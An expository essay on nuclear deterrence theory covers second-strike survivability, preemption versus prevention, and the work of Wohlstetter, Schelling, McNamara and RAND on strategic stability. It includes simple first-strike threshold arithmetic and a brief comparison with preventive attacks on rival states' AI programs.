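# Visibly survivable nuclear forces, the incentive to strike first, and the comparison with AI programs

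## What is a second strike, and how does preemption differ from prevention?

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already absorbed a nuclear attack. Every nuclear state has tried to build forces able to deliver one (Defense Priorities, 2022). In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American strategists including Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling concluded that a country can be safer when its enemy's retaliatory forces are secure as well as its own. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) describes that idea as arguably the intellectual basis of the 1972 arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and asks what it can teach about newer technologies. One is advanced artificial intelligence, where a state might be tempted to attack a rival's program before it matures.

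The strategists concluded that a state should want its enemy's missiles to be safe from attack, because an enemy who expects to lose his missiles in the first hour of a war has a reason to fire them before then. This runs against ordinary military thinking, since a general would normally want to be able to destroy the enemy's weapons.

Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, said something similar in an interview that the *Saturday Evening Post* printed a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis; the CIA (1962) kept a copy. When the journalist Stewart Alsop asked whether the Soviet Union would in time acquire a force that could survive an American attack and retaliate, McNamara agreed that it would, and Alsop summed up his attitude as "the sooner, the better." McNamara's stated reason was narrower than the strategists'. He thought that a Soviet Union with exposed missiles, if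 it attacked at all, would probably fire at bases and cities together, because it would have nothing left for a further strike. If both sides had secure forces, he thought, it would be more possible to confine a nuclear exchange to military targets. He also made the strategists' general argument directly about the United States, saying that because it had a sure second-strike capability, there was "no pressure on us whatsoever to preempt."

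### Bombers on bases, missiles at sea

The University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* defines a "first strike" as any attack on an adversary before the adversary attacks. McNamara (1967) pointed out in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* that strategists normally use the term more strictly, so that a state has a first-strike capability only if it can eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. In the strict sense, which is more useful here, a first strike is a nuclear attack made before the other side attacks and aimed mainly at destroying its ability to retaliate. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive the first strike.

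Counterforce means targeting the other side's weapons and command systems instead of its cities. A first strike in the strict sense has to be counterforce, since its purpose is to disarm, but a counterforce strike can also be retaliatory. McNamara's "no-cities" option of 1962, for example, was a plan to hit Soviet military targets after an attack on the United States.

Whether a first strike can work depends on the survivability of its target, which is the degree to which a force would keep working after an attack. In 1957 almost all American nuclear striking power sat on about 42 aboveground bomber bases, and Alsop reckoned that a single hydrogen bomb per base might all but eliminate it. Adding bombers to those bases would hardly have helped, because an attacker would still have faced the same 42 targets in known positions. Ten years later the United States also had 41 Polaris submarines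 with 656 missile launchers, and McNamara told his San Francisco audience that most of them were under the sea at any moment. Even an attacker with thousands of accurate warheads would not have known where to aim them to hit the submerged submarines.

Whether a weapon can survive an attack depends as much on how a state deploys it as on the weapon itself. By late 1962 the Air Force kept half of its 1,500 strategic bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes, and a chain of radars covering the northern approaches would have given them the warning they needed. The same aircraft that had been easy targets in 1957 could now escape. But missiles fired from Cuba would have come from a direction that no warning system covered. Alsop interpreted the Soviet deployment there as an attempt to get around the radars and make the bombers vulnerable again.

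Intact missiles alone are not enough for a second strike. *Defense*, a Time report on McNamara's testimony about the atomic arsenal, described a second-strike weapon as one whose communications and other intricate systems still work after an attack. McNamara used the same standard to argue against very large warheads. The huge missiles that carry them are harder and costlier to protect, camouflage or move, which makes them poor weapons for retaliation however destructive they are.

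### "About to attack" and "stronger later"

A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to attack, and a preventive attack because it believes the enemy will grow dangerously stronger later. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND monograph, describes preemption as driven by a desire to strike first rather than second, and prevention by a desire to fight sooner rather than later.

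In his 2011 article *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes preemption from prevention by what the attacker hopes to gain. A preemptor wants the military advantage of striking first, while a preventer wants to stop a shift in relative power, on the logic of "better now than later". Preemptors do not want a war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want one in the short term because they expect to fight under worse conditions if they wait.

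Governments have blurred the line between preemption and prevention, sometimes to their advantage. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for attacks on threats that had not yet fully formed, and Washington and London called the 2003 invasion of Iraq preemptive in the same sense. By the older usage that war was preventive, because Iraq did not seem poised to attack. The label matters legally because international law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defense but usually does not accept preventive ones.

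Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the standard example of preemption. Israeli leaders expected a coordinated assault by their neighbors, so they launched a surprise attack that devastated the Arab air forces. *Striking First* calls it arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war of the preceding century. Strategists therefore have almost no real cases to learn from when they reason about nuclear preemption, and most of the literature on preemptive attack concerns a war between the United States and the Soviet Union that never took place.

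Israel also provides a clear example of prevention. In 1981 its aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor because it feared what Iraq could do once it had nuclear weapons. Levy classes the raid as a limited preventive strike and uses it to show that even a modest change in power can provoke an attack if it takes a rival across an important military threshold, most clearly the nuclear one. *Striking First* treats Osirak as harder to classify, because Israeli leaders believed that their opportunity to destroy the reactor was closing and that they had to act at once, an urgency more typical of preemption. The raid is still better classed as preventive, because that urgency came from Israel's shrinking chance of success rather than from an impending Iraqi attack.

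Germany had both motives in 1914. German military leaders were confident that for years to come they could win a war against Russia alone, but they feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against both Russia and its ally France. This fear gave them a preventive motive, based partly on an overestimate of how fast the Russian economy was growing. Once the July crisis began, Germany also had a preemptive motive. Militaries across Europe generally believed that an attacking army would overwhelm a defending one, so Germany, Russia and France each had a reason to move before the others did.

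According to Levy, German leaders wanted the war but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first, so that Russia would take the blame. A state with a purely preventive motive can wait like this much more easily than one that fears an imminent attack, because it cares more about which year the war comes than about who moves first in a given week. This is one reason to treat prevention, as Levy does, as a motive that can operate alongside others. He says he knows of no war that the preventive motive alone was sufficient to cause.

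If every general in 1914 had believed that defense beat attack, there would have been much less reason to rush to move first in July. Germany would still have feared how strong Russia would be by 1917, although a German offensive would also have looked less likely to succeed. Removing the reward for moving first therefore reduces the motive for preemption directly, but affects the motive for prevention only indirectly, by making an attack look less promising.

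According to Levy, when a state considers a limited preventive strike, those prospects depend on how the target will respond, how much harm that response will do, whether the strike will cripple the threatening capability, and how soon the target could rebuild. If it could rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. Leaders also have to weigh the future they fear if they don't strike. The case for attacking now is stronger if the shift in power is large or looks permanent. A fast shift leaves less time to find allies or build up arms instead. Even so, Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death," and states often let a rival rise. Britain did not fight the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet or the Chinese nuclear program.

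A state considering preemption has to judge, often within days or hours, whether the enemy is committed to using forces it already has, while a state considering prevention has to forecast what its rival will be able to do years from now. Evidence that would calm the fear of an imminent attack, such as bombers returning to their hangars, may do nothing to calm the fear of a rival's future strength.

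### First-strike advantage, crisis stability and mutual vulnerability

First-strike advantage is how much better off a state is if it strikes first than if its enemy does. It doesn't compare either outcome with peace, so it can be large even when both are catastrophes that no sane leader would choose. If two countries each keep all their nuclear weapons on bombers at a few known bases, whichever attacks first may disarm the other, so the advantage is enormous. If they keep the weapons on submarines at sea instead, the country that attacks first still suffers retaliation, so it gains little by striking first.

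Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. In calm times, leaders on both sides can choose between attacking and continued peace, and peace is clearly better. In a crisis, they may come to think war is unavoidable, which leaves only a choice between striking first and being second. Two countries that keep their bombers on open runways might stay at peace for years, but a crisis could quickly give each a reason to attack first, because the bombers are easy to destroy on the ground.

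Mutual vulnerability is a condition in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. The term refers to the vulnerability of the two societies, not of their retaliatory weapons, which must be able to survive that strike. Describing the American ability to retaliate in 1967, McNamara said that US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of them, if they reached the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry.

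Neither side needs to match the other's arsenal. According to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a study of Chinese military and academic texts, most Chinese authors argue that a "medium" nuclear power does not need parity with the United States as long as mutual vulnerability holds. Many of them historically thought a lean stockpile would be enough. But they argue that this depends partly on the stronger side, which must refrain from undermining the weaker side's second strike. Otherwise, the weaker side will have to improve its forces to keep up, leading to an arms race.

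The rival also has to believe that a second strike is possible. In an interview that the National Security Archive published long after he left office, McNamara said that a stable nuclear world requires each side to be confident that it can deter the other. A submarine fleet does not deter an enemy who doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it exists.

### From missiles to AI programs

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025) ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks, could tempt states into war. They examine preventive war, in which a state attacks because it fears the balance of power that a rival's growing AI program could bring about, even if it expects no imminent attack. They judge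 the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms, and think a state is relatively more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on the technology than to prevent one.

The first question is whether visibly survivable nuclear forces reduce the incentive to preempt. The second is whether the same reasoning applies to preventive attacks on an AI program, so that a rival would be less inclined to attack if it saw that the program could withstand sabotage or bombing.

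Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second. A retaliatory force threatens harm if someone attacks it, so a rival can avoid that harm by not attacking. But a growing AI program may frighten a rival even if nobody attacks it, and waiting gives the program more time to grow.

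## Why did strategists come to want both sides' forces to be safe?

The idea that both sides' forces should be safe grew out of a question about where to keep American bombers. In the summer of 1951, US Air Force staff asked the RAND Corporation, a research organization, how effective the bombers would be after a Soviet atomic attack. RAND's first answers dealt only with protecting the American force. Within ten years, Thomas Schelling was arguing that the United States should want Soviet weapons to be safe as well.

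### Bombers on exposed bases

Albert Wohlstetter led the RAND study *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), on the best way to base the bombers that the Air Force expected to have from 1956 to 1961. Most of these would be medium-range B-47s, which could reach targets about 1,750 nautical miles away without refueling. The Soviet industrial heartland lay at least 3,300 nautical miles from the nearest bases in the United States. The Air Force had therefore planned to keep most of its bombers on 30 American bases in peacetime and move them to about 70 overseas bases once a war began.

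Bombers on overseas bases were closer to their targets, but also to Soviet bombers. Five-sixths of the planned overseas bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, so a submarine could attack them with very little warning, and crews would rarely have had time to fly their aircraft away. Wohlstetter and colleagues calculated that a small number of atomic bombs would destroy most of the bombers there.

The American bases were much safer, but only if the crews had enough warning. Without it, a single mass attack with 120 Soviet bombs assigned to the bomber force could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers. Adequate warning would reduce the loss to below 20 percent.

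One option was to fly every mission from the United States and refuel in the air. This required so many tankers that a campaign against Soviet industry would have cost more than three times as much as one with refueling stops on the ground. As a compromise, Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended keeping the bombers at American bases and landing them overseas only briefly to refuel. They also wanted more radar and a faster evacuation, with an automatic alarm sensitive enough to trigger an evacuation two or three times a year.

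They preferred this system because it could destroy more than any of the others. They valued the safety of American bombers because a bomber destroyed on the ground could not hit anything in the Soviet Union, and by this measure the safety of Soviet bombers had no value.

The proposed defenses depended on warning, and their designers already doubted it would last. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) judged that the defenses planned for the 1950s would be useless against a ballistic missile that arrived with essentially no warning, and they thought the Soviet Union might have one by the end of the decade.

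In *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), RAND's analysts took up the missile threat and argued that a large, unprotected bomber force could be worse than no deterrent. Such a force would invite the attack it was supposed to prevent, because the Soviet Union could win by striking first, and only by striking first. They recommended about fifty measures, including shelters for aircraft and spare airfields from which surviving bombers could strike back. They put the cost at roughly 5 percent of planned government spending on the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the bombers, and on its defense.

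The analysts also rejected the argument that the United States could make up for its vulnerable bombers by preempting a Soviet attack. They replied that an American government could not make so large a decision quickly enough, or keep it secret while it consulted. Even a preventive war would have required a protected force, to deter the Soviet Union while the United States got ready.

In 1956, RAND analysts briefly considered the safety of the Soviet force. They wrote that both sides could protect their weapons, so the United States could not be sure of destroying the Soviet force even if it struck first. They called the possibility of protecting the American force the most important source of stability. They treated the safety of Soviet weapons as a fact that American planners had to accept, but did not call it desirable.

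### Owning bombs and being able to retaliate

In the late 1950s most writers on nuclear war thought such a war was almost impossible because both sides had hydrogen bombs. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that they were wrong. It became the best-known statement of the difference between having nuclear weapons and being able to deter an attack with them.

Wohlstetter criticized, among others, the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters, each would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack of that size.

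The columnist Joseph Alsop agreed that numbers mattered but mistakenly thought they favored the defender, because an attacker would have to hit some 400 American bomber bases in the NATO countries alone within a very short time. Wohlstetter replied that there were less than a tenth as many bases as Alsop thought, and that a great power could fire a thousand missiles anyway. By the time Wohlstetter's essay appeared, Alsop had changed his mind.

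Wohlstetter wrote that to deter an attack "means being able to strike back in spite of it." He then listed six hurdles a force has to clear before it can strike back.

| What the force has to do | A difficulty that Wohlstetter saw |
|---|---|
| Operate year after year in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without accidents | Keeping armed bombers in the air is expensive and increases the risk of an accident |
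| Survive the enemy's attack | Bombers on alert may escape other bombers, but not missiles fired from the sea |
| Make the decision to retaliate and communicate it | The enemy can jam long-distance signals or destroy communication centers |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | Most American bombers needed tankers or a stop overseas |
| Get through the enemy's fighters and missile defenses | Small missiles can carry few decoys and jammers |
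| Destroy the target despite shelters or evacuation | Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unsheltered city, but about sixty would be necessary if the people had strong shelters |

A weapon has to clear every hurdle, so fairly good odds at each one can still leave poor odds overall. If a bomber had an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, and the chances were independent, only about one bomber in three would destroy its target. A real enemy would do better than this arithmetic assumes, because he could study the force and concentrate on its weakest point.

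Buying more weapons or spreading them out was not enough, because the defender would run out of money before the attacker did. Wohlstetter estimated that an unprotected squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, would cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and that a missile able to destroy it might cost sixteen million. Even after he allowed for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

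Even a force that could survive an attack and strike back through the enemy's defenses might not prevent war, because leaders compare the risks of attacking with the risks of waiting. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders expected to lose fewer than that by striking first, they might do so rather than accept a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, risk a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe, or wait for an American attack they believed was coming.

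Wohlstetter's essay first considers the other side's safety when it discusses the fear of an American attack. He asked readers to imagine that the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's weapons and society with an opening blow. He compared this to a gun duel in an old Western, in which each man can hope to survive only by shooting first. But if the victim of a first blow could still do catastrophic damage in return, both sides would have a strong reason not to shoot. It would also be safer for them to wait when an alarm was ambiguous. The Air Force, for example, had adopted a procedure under which bombers that took off on a warning turned back unless specifically ordered to continue.

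Wohlstetter applied the same reasoning to Thor and Jupiter, the medium-range missiles that the United States was preparing to place in Europe. They would be so close to the Soviet Union that they would probably not survive an attack, but the United States could use them in a surprise attack on poorly protected Soviet forces. He warned that such weapons would look like preparation for a first strike and could provoke a war. He did not object to foreign bases in general, and later told a critic, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, that he considered them indispensable.

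He also admitted that protecting weapons by dispersing them, moving them around and keeping them on high alert makes a deliberate attack less attractive but an accidental war somewhat more likely.

### Why an enemy's exposed weapons are dangerous

Schelling, an economist, treated surprise attack as a problem of mutual distrust. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether two sides could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted.

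Schelling (1960) opens a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would prefer to leave, and the householder would be happy to let him. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Each man therefore has a reason to fire in self-defense, even though neither wants a fight. Schelling's formal model of this situation gave a less simple result, but the story shows that an enemy's fear is dangerous, because a frightened burglar is more likely to shoot.

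The same chapter compares the two sides to business partners who do not fully trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they cannot do business until both feel safe. Similarly, a country might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by visibly giving up some of its own ability to attack by surprise.

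In the next chapter, "Surprise Attack and Disarmament," Schelling turned this into a general argument about weapons. He argued that mutual vulnerability, and not merely the power of each to destroy the other, keeps two hostile countries safe from each other. He concluded that if the Soviet Union had to worry about an American surprise attack on its weapons, the United States had to worry too.

By this reasoning, a weapon is threatening if it rewards striking first. A weapon that can kill people but cannot damage the other side's missiles or bombers gives its owner no reason to use it first, since the enemy could still retaliate with full force. Schelling called such a weapon "profoundly defensive." A weapon accurate enough to destroy missiles in their shelters is most useful before those missiles are launched, so it rewards the side that strikes first. An exposed weapon also encourages striking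 first, because its owner may lose it by waiting. Schelling thought that most real weapons fell between these extremes. He therefore did not propose abolishing every weapon that might be useful in a first strike, since that could have left too little for retaliation.

Schelling openly stated an unpleasant consequence of the argument, which is that the weapons worth protecting are the ones that kill civilians. He compared this to the old custom of exchanging hostages, in which each side guaranteed its promises by putting its own people in the other's power. The strategist Bernard Brodie had gone further in 1959 and suggested that deterrence might call for "super-dirty" bombs, so that the enemy would fear even the few that got through. Schelling agreed that this followed from the argument, though he said a country might not want to offer quite so many hostages.

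Wanting both sides' forces to be safe also led to unusual conclusions about disarmament. If the two sides agreed to move their missile bases farther apart, their missiles would be less accurate. Cities would gain almost nothing, since a very large bomb that misses by two or three miles still destroys a city. But a missile in a concrete shelter would be much harder to hit, so retaliation would be more certain. Schelling even thought that an agreement allowing each side more missiles could sometimes be safer than one allowing fewer.

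Schelling developed this thinking with the political scientist Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit the damage if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. They left open whether the best agreements would reduce weapons, change how states deployed them, or even increase some kinds. Earlier proposals had usually measured success by how many weapons governments gave up. By Schelling and Halperin's standard, a treaty that removed half of each side's weapons could be a failure if the remaining ones were easy to destroy.

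### Why Polaris became the model

Polaris was a solid-fueled missile that the US Navy was developing for launch from submarines. In 1958 Wohlstetter expected it to survive an attack unusually well, because the submarines would move and stay hidden. But he warned against treating it as a complete solution. The submarines would have serious trouble receiving orders in a war, and the missile was too small to carry many decoys. It also had neither the accuracy nor the explosive power to be effective against a population in good shelters.

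Schelling saw some of the same features of Polaris as strengths. Its missile was too inaccurate to be of much use against protected Soviet forces, so a Soviet leader had less reason to fear that the United States would use it to disarm him. An enemy could not easily find the submarine, so its crew could wait without losing the ability to fire. Polaris was therefore close to the ideal weapon in Schelling's theory, one that could punish an attack but offered little reward for attacking first.

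Schelling added that the United States should hope to see such submarines "in adequate numbers on both sides," and perhaps should not even wish to be the only country that had them. Most military planners would have considered a Soviet fleet that the Navy could not find a disaster. Schelling accepted that the Navy had to keep looking for better ways to detect submarines, since the Soviet Union might discover a method first and the research would help American submarines hide, but he hoped the search would fail. He also acknowledged that he had simplified by treating a submarine the enemy cannot find as one the enemy cannot defeat. This left out the communications problem, which Wohlstetter thought severe.

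### Who first wanted both sides to be safe?

Others had written on this subject before Wohlstetter and Schelling, who are often named together in accounts of the idea but did not say quite the same thing. Schelling complained in 1960 that people working on deterrence had produced very little theory. Among the exceptions he named were a 1956 article by C. W. Sherwin, *Securing Peace Through Military Technology*, and a paper by Warren Amster that Sherwin had cited. RAND's analysts were also writing about stability and protected forces in 1956.

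In *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2021), the historian Benjamin Wilson traces Schelling's idea of stability more to macroeconomics than to game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice usually associated with him. Schelling's language gives this some support. He described growing mutual fear as a "multiplier" effect, a term from Keynesian economics. He could produce this effect most directly by treating each side's nervousness as a response to the other's.

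The RAND studies have a strong claim to originating the idea that a country is safer when its own retaliatory force can survive. Wohlstetter came closer to saying that the enemy's force should be able to survive too, with his gun duel and his warning about missiles in Europe. Schelling said this explicitly and worked out what it meant for submarines, missile bases and treaties.

The two ideas lead to different policies. A government that cares only about its own safety can hide its missiles while building weapons to destroy the enemy's. Schelling's reasoning suggests that this is dangerous in a crisis, even if the government's own force is secure. The threat of retaliation gives the enemy good reason not to attack while it expects peace. But if it comes to expect war, perhaps because of a false alarm, it may fire its exposed missiles before it loses them. If its missiles are safe, it can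 wait and find out whether the alarm is real.

### McNamara's two positions

By late 1962 the secretary of defense, McNamara, also wanted both sides' forces to be safe. His remarks to Stewart Alsop in favor of a survivable Soviet force were published on 1 December. According to a CIA memorandum written a few days earlier, Alsop called the article the most important piece he had ever written.

McNamara's official policy partly conflicted with the aim of keeping both sides' forces safe. *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (1962), delivered at Ann Arbor in June, had set out his plan to answer a Soviet attack by striking military targets and sparing cities. That policy might have saved many lives in a war, but it required weapons that could hit Soviet forces, and Schelling thought such weapons would make a frightened Soviet leader more likely to strike first.

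According to *Promise and Power*, Shapley's (1993) biography of McNamara, Alsop's article was supposed to explain this policy, although McNamara had been retreating from it almost since he announced it. The British and French governments were angry because they thought the policy threatened their control of their own nuclear forces. The main problem, in Shapley's account, was that the policy made McNamara sound as if he were planning a preemptive first strike, despite officials' denials. His remarks about a survivable Soviet force may have been partly meant to correct that impression, since a government that planned to disarm the Soviet Union would hardly welcome a Soviet force it could not destroy. The remarks also fitted his hope that both sides might spare cities.

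In his 1967 speech, McNamara put much more weight on the destruction of society. He said deterrence meant that aggression would be certain suicide for the attacker's whole society, even if it began with an all-out attack on American forces, command systems, industry and cities. He said the Soviet Union also had a credible second-strike capability, and that because each side could retaliate, both had the strongest possible motive to avoid a nuclear war.

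## How does survivability change the decision to strike first?

In a crisis, a government that fears a nuclear attack can strike at once or wait and risk being struck first. McNamara's claim that secure forces discourage both sides from starting a war depends on how those two choices compare. Simple arithmetic shows when waiting is better and how much the survivability of the rival's forces matters.

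### The threshold for striking first

Suppose a government counts the cost of no war as 0, the cost of a war in which it strikes first as F, and the cost of a war in which the rival strikes first as S. It thinks that if it waits, the rival will strike with probability p. Striking first costs F. Waiting costs S with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p × S. Striking first is the cheaper choice only if p × S is greater than F, which means only if

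p > F/S.

If S is 100 and the rival could barely retaliate, F might be 20. The threshold would then be 0.2, so the government would do better to strike first if it thought the chance of an attack was above 20 percent. If the rival could retaliate almost as hard as it could attack, F might be 90, and the government would have to be more than 90 percent sure that an attack was coming. If F were as high as S, striking first would be no better than waiting, even if the government were certain of an attack.

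F depends mainly on the damage that the rival's surviving forces would do, so a country that protects its own missiles raises its rival's threshold. Its own threshold is high only if the rival's missiles are safe, which is why Schelling could welcome Soviet missile submarines.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg (1960) called this threshold the "critical risk" of an enemy strike. His version also allowed for losses in peacetime, N, since a country might be losing a limited war or facing an uprising. The threshold then becomes (F − N)/(S − N). With F at 90 and S at 100, raising N from 0 to 50 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. If F and N are both 20, the threshold is zero, so even a government with no fear of attack would see striking first as no worse than waiting.

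Ellsberg used the threshold to restate Wohlstetter's objection to putting exposed medium-range missiles in Europe. The missiles would hardly change F for the Soviet Union but would raise S sharply. If F went from 60 to 62 and S from 80 to 100, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.62. Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American strike, so p would rise as the threshold fell. Polaris submarines would raise the Soviet threshold, because they would increase F without increasing S much.

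This reasoning assumes that leaders weigh each cost by its probability and choose the option with the lower total. Ellsberg did not think they always would. American estimates of Soviet costs could be wrong, and a subordinate might act without orders. He therefore wanted waiting to look much better than striking, so that a mistake or a sudden change would be less likely to reverse the decision.

### Where the cost of striking first comes from

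To estimate F, analysts calculate how many weapons would survive an attack. A top-secret American paper, *Stability* (1958), used a mathematical model of surprise and retaliatory missile attacks to develop criteria for judging inspection schemes. A much simpler example shows how such models work.

Imagine a country with 200 missiles in fixed, known positions. An attacker aims two warheads at each missile, and each warhead has an independent 80 percent chance of destroying it. A missile survives only if both warheads fail, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The attacker uses 400 warheads and leaves 8 missiles.

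Now suppose the same country keeps 100 of its 200 missiles on submarines that the attacker cannot find. Four of the 100 fixed missiles survive, along with all 100 at sea. That leaves 104 for retaliation, 13 times as many as when all 200 were fixed. Without submarines, the country would need 2,600 fixed missiles for 104 to survive, assuming the attacker could still aim two warheads at each.

The figure of 8 survivors assumes that the warheads fail independently. If whatever made one warhead miss also made the other warhead aimed at the same missile miss, 40 missiles would survive. An attacker who had never fought such a war could not be sure which figure was closer to the truth. This uncertainty matters less when the defender has a submarine force, because most of the surviving missiles would be on submarines that the attacker had not targeted.

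F does not rise in proportion to the number of surviving warheads. A country has only so many cities and bases, so the hundredth warhead to arrive usually does less additional harm than the first.

In the late 1980s RAND analysts used this kind of calculation to compare whole arsenals. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. They called a situation stable if neither superpower thought the other had a motive to strike first in a crisis, and they found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. Kent and Thaler developed the method further in a full report, *First-Strike Stability* (1989).

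In *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canavan (2001) combined both countries' thresholds into a stability index by multiplying one country's ratio of F to S by the other's. The index is 0.81 if both ratios are 0.9, and 0.04 if both are 0.2. It doesn't show whether the two ratios are similar. An index of about 0.2 could mean that both countries have a ratio of 0.45, or that one has a ratio of 1 and the other a ratio of 0.2. In the second case, one government has no reason to preempt and the other has a strong one.

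Canavan's example shows how a force can become more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. He gave each side 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 survivable ones, then increased the number of warheads on each vulnerable missile. With three warheads on each, the ratio of F to S fell to about 0.6. Each vulnerable missile could destroy more in a first strike, and the enemy could destroy more warheads by hitting it.

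Canavan's result also depends heavily on what counts as a cost. He assumed that each side wanted to damage the other as well as to protect itself, so even peace had a cost, which he put at 0.38. Above about 3.5 warheads per vulnerable missile, striking first cost less than peace. A government that cared only about its own losses would always lose less by staying at peace. Even governments that also wanted to damage the other side became cautious if they could not tell who would get to strike first. With five warheads per vulnerable missile, each would enter the conflict only if it thought its chance of going first was above about 88 percent.

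Missile defenses can also lower the threshold. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that a nationwide defense by either superpower generally made first-strike stability worse. A defense protects its owner best after the owner has struck first, because fewer missiles are left to retaliate. In the 200-missile example above, a defense that can stop 50 missiles would stop a quarter of an attack by all 200, but nearly half of a retaliation by 104 and all of a retaliation by 8.

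### Limits on the number of missiles

Schelling used similar arithmetic to argue that a treaty allowing more missiles could be safer than one allowing fewer. He supposed that a country needed 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying its target.

| Missiles the defender has | Missiles the attacker must destroy to leave 100 | Missiles the attacker must fire | Attacking missiles per defending missile |
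|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 300 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 700 | 2,400 | 3 |

If a treaty allowed each side 200 missiles, either could reduce the other to 100 by firing all its own, and a few hidden missiles would take the other below the safe number. If the treaty allowed 800 each, a cheater would have to hide another 1,600 to reduce the other side to 100. A higher limit therefore makes small violations less frightening, and neither side has to panic if it falls slightly behind.

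The numbers are for an attacker that cannot see which targets it has destroyed before it fires again. An attacker that could see this would waste fewer missiles, but on average it would still need 600 missiles against 400 targets and 1,400 against 800, which is more than an equal limit on both sides would allow.

Multiple warheads weaken the argument much more. Schelling counted one shot per missile. If each missile carried three separately aimed warheads, a limit of 800 missiles would give each side 2,400 warheads, exactly enough for the attack. The higher limit would then be no safer than one of 200 single-warhead missiles. Schelling warned that his missile duel was too simple to justify an arms race, and used it only to show that cutting missile numbers does not automatically make war less likely.

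Kent and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the much larger arsenals of the 1980s. They found that merely cutting American and Soviet forces would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapons and how each side deployed them mattered more than the total. They therefore recommended combining cuts with safer basing. In Schelling's example, a country with 100 missiles on submarines that nobody could find would still have all 100 after an attack under any of the three limits.

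### Can fear alone start a war?

Comparing p with the threshold assumes that p is fixed, but the rival's decision depends partly on its own fear of attack. If each government feared the other's fear, p might keep rising until it crossed the threshold. Schelling asked whether this could happen to two rational opponents.

He began by guessing a separate probability for each fear in his story of the householder and the burglar, but the list of guesses didn't explain how one fear produced the next.

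Schelling then built a game in which two countries decide whether to attack. Peace is worth 1 to each country, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Both countries therefore prefer peace to a successful surprise attack. However, each has some probability of attacking when it should not, perhaps through irrationality or an accident, and both countries know both probabilities.

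If each country has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake, choosing peace is worth 0.64 on average, because there is a 64 percent chance that neither does and the gains and losses from one-sided attacks cancel out. Choosing to attack is worth 0.4, because it has an 80 percent chance of gaining 0.5, so both countries choose peace. If each has an 80 percent chance of attacking by mistake, peace is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack.

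More generally, a country chooses peace as long as the other's probability of a mistaken attack is below 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. Here that limit is 0.5. The F/S rule would give one third, since striking first is worth 0.5 less than peace and suffering a surprise attack is worth 1.5 less. Schelling's limit is higher because a country that attacks in his game gains no surprise if its rival attacks at the same time.

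In this game fears do not compound. Below the limit, the danger of war comes only from the mistakes that both sides already know about, because both can see that neither probability justifies an attack, and so each knows that the other has no reason to attack out of fear. Above the limit, war is certain. If one country's probability is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2, for example, the more reliable country attacks in self-defense. The less reliable one expects this and attacks too, although it would have preferred peace.

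In the same game, a country can gain by limiting its own ability to attack. Suppose its probability of a mistaken attack is 0.2 and its rival's is 0.6. Attacking is worth 0.2 to the country and choosing peace is worth 0.12, so it plans to attack. The rival expects this and attacks as well, and both end up with 0. If the rival could see that the country was unable to attack by surprise, attacking would be worth nothing to the country. It would choose peace, which would then be worth 0.08, and the rival could safely do the same.

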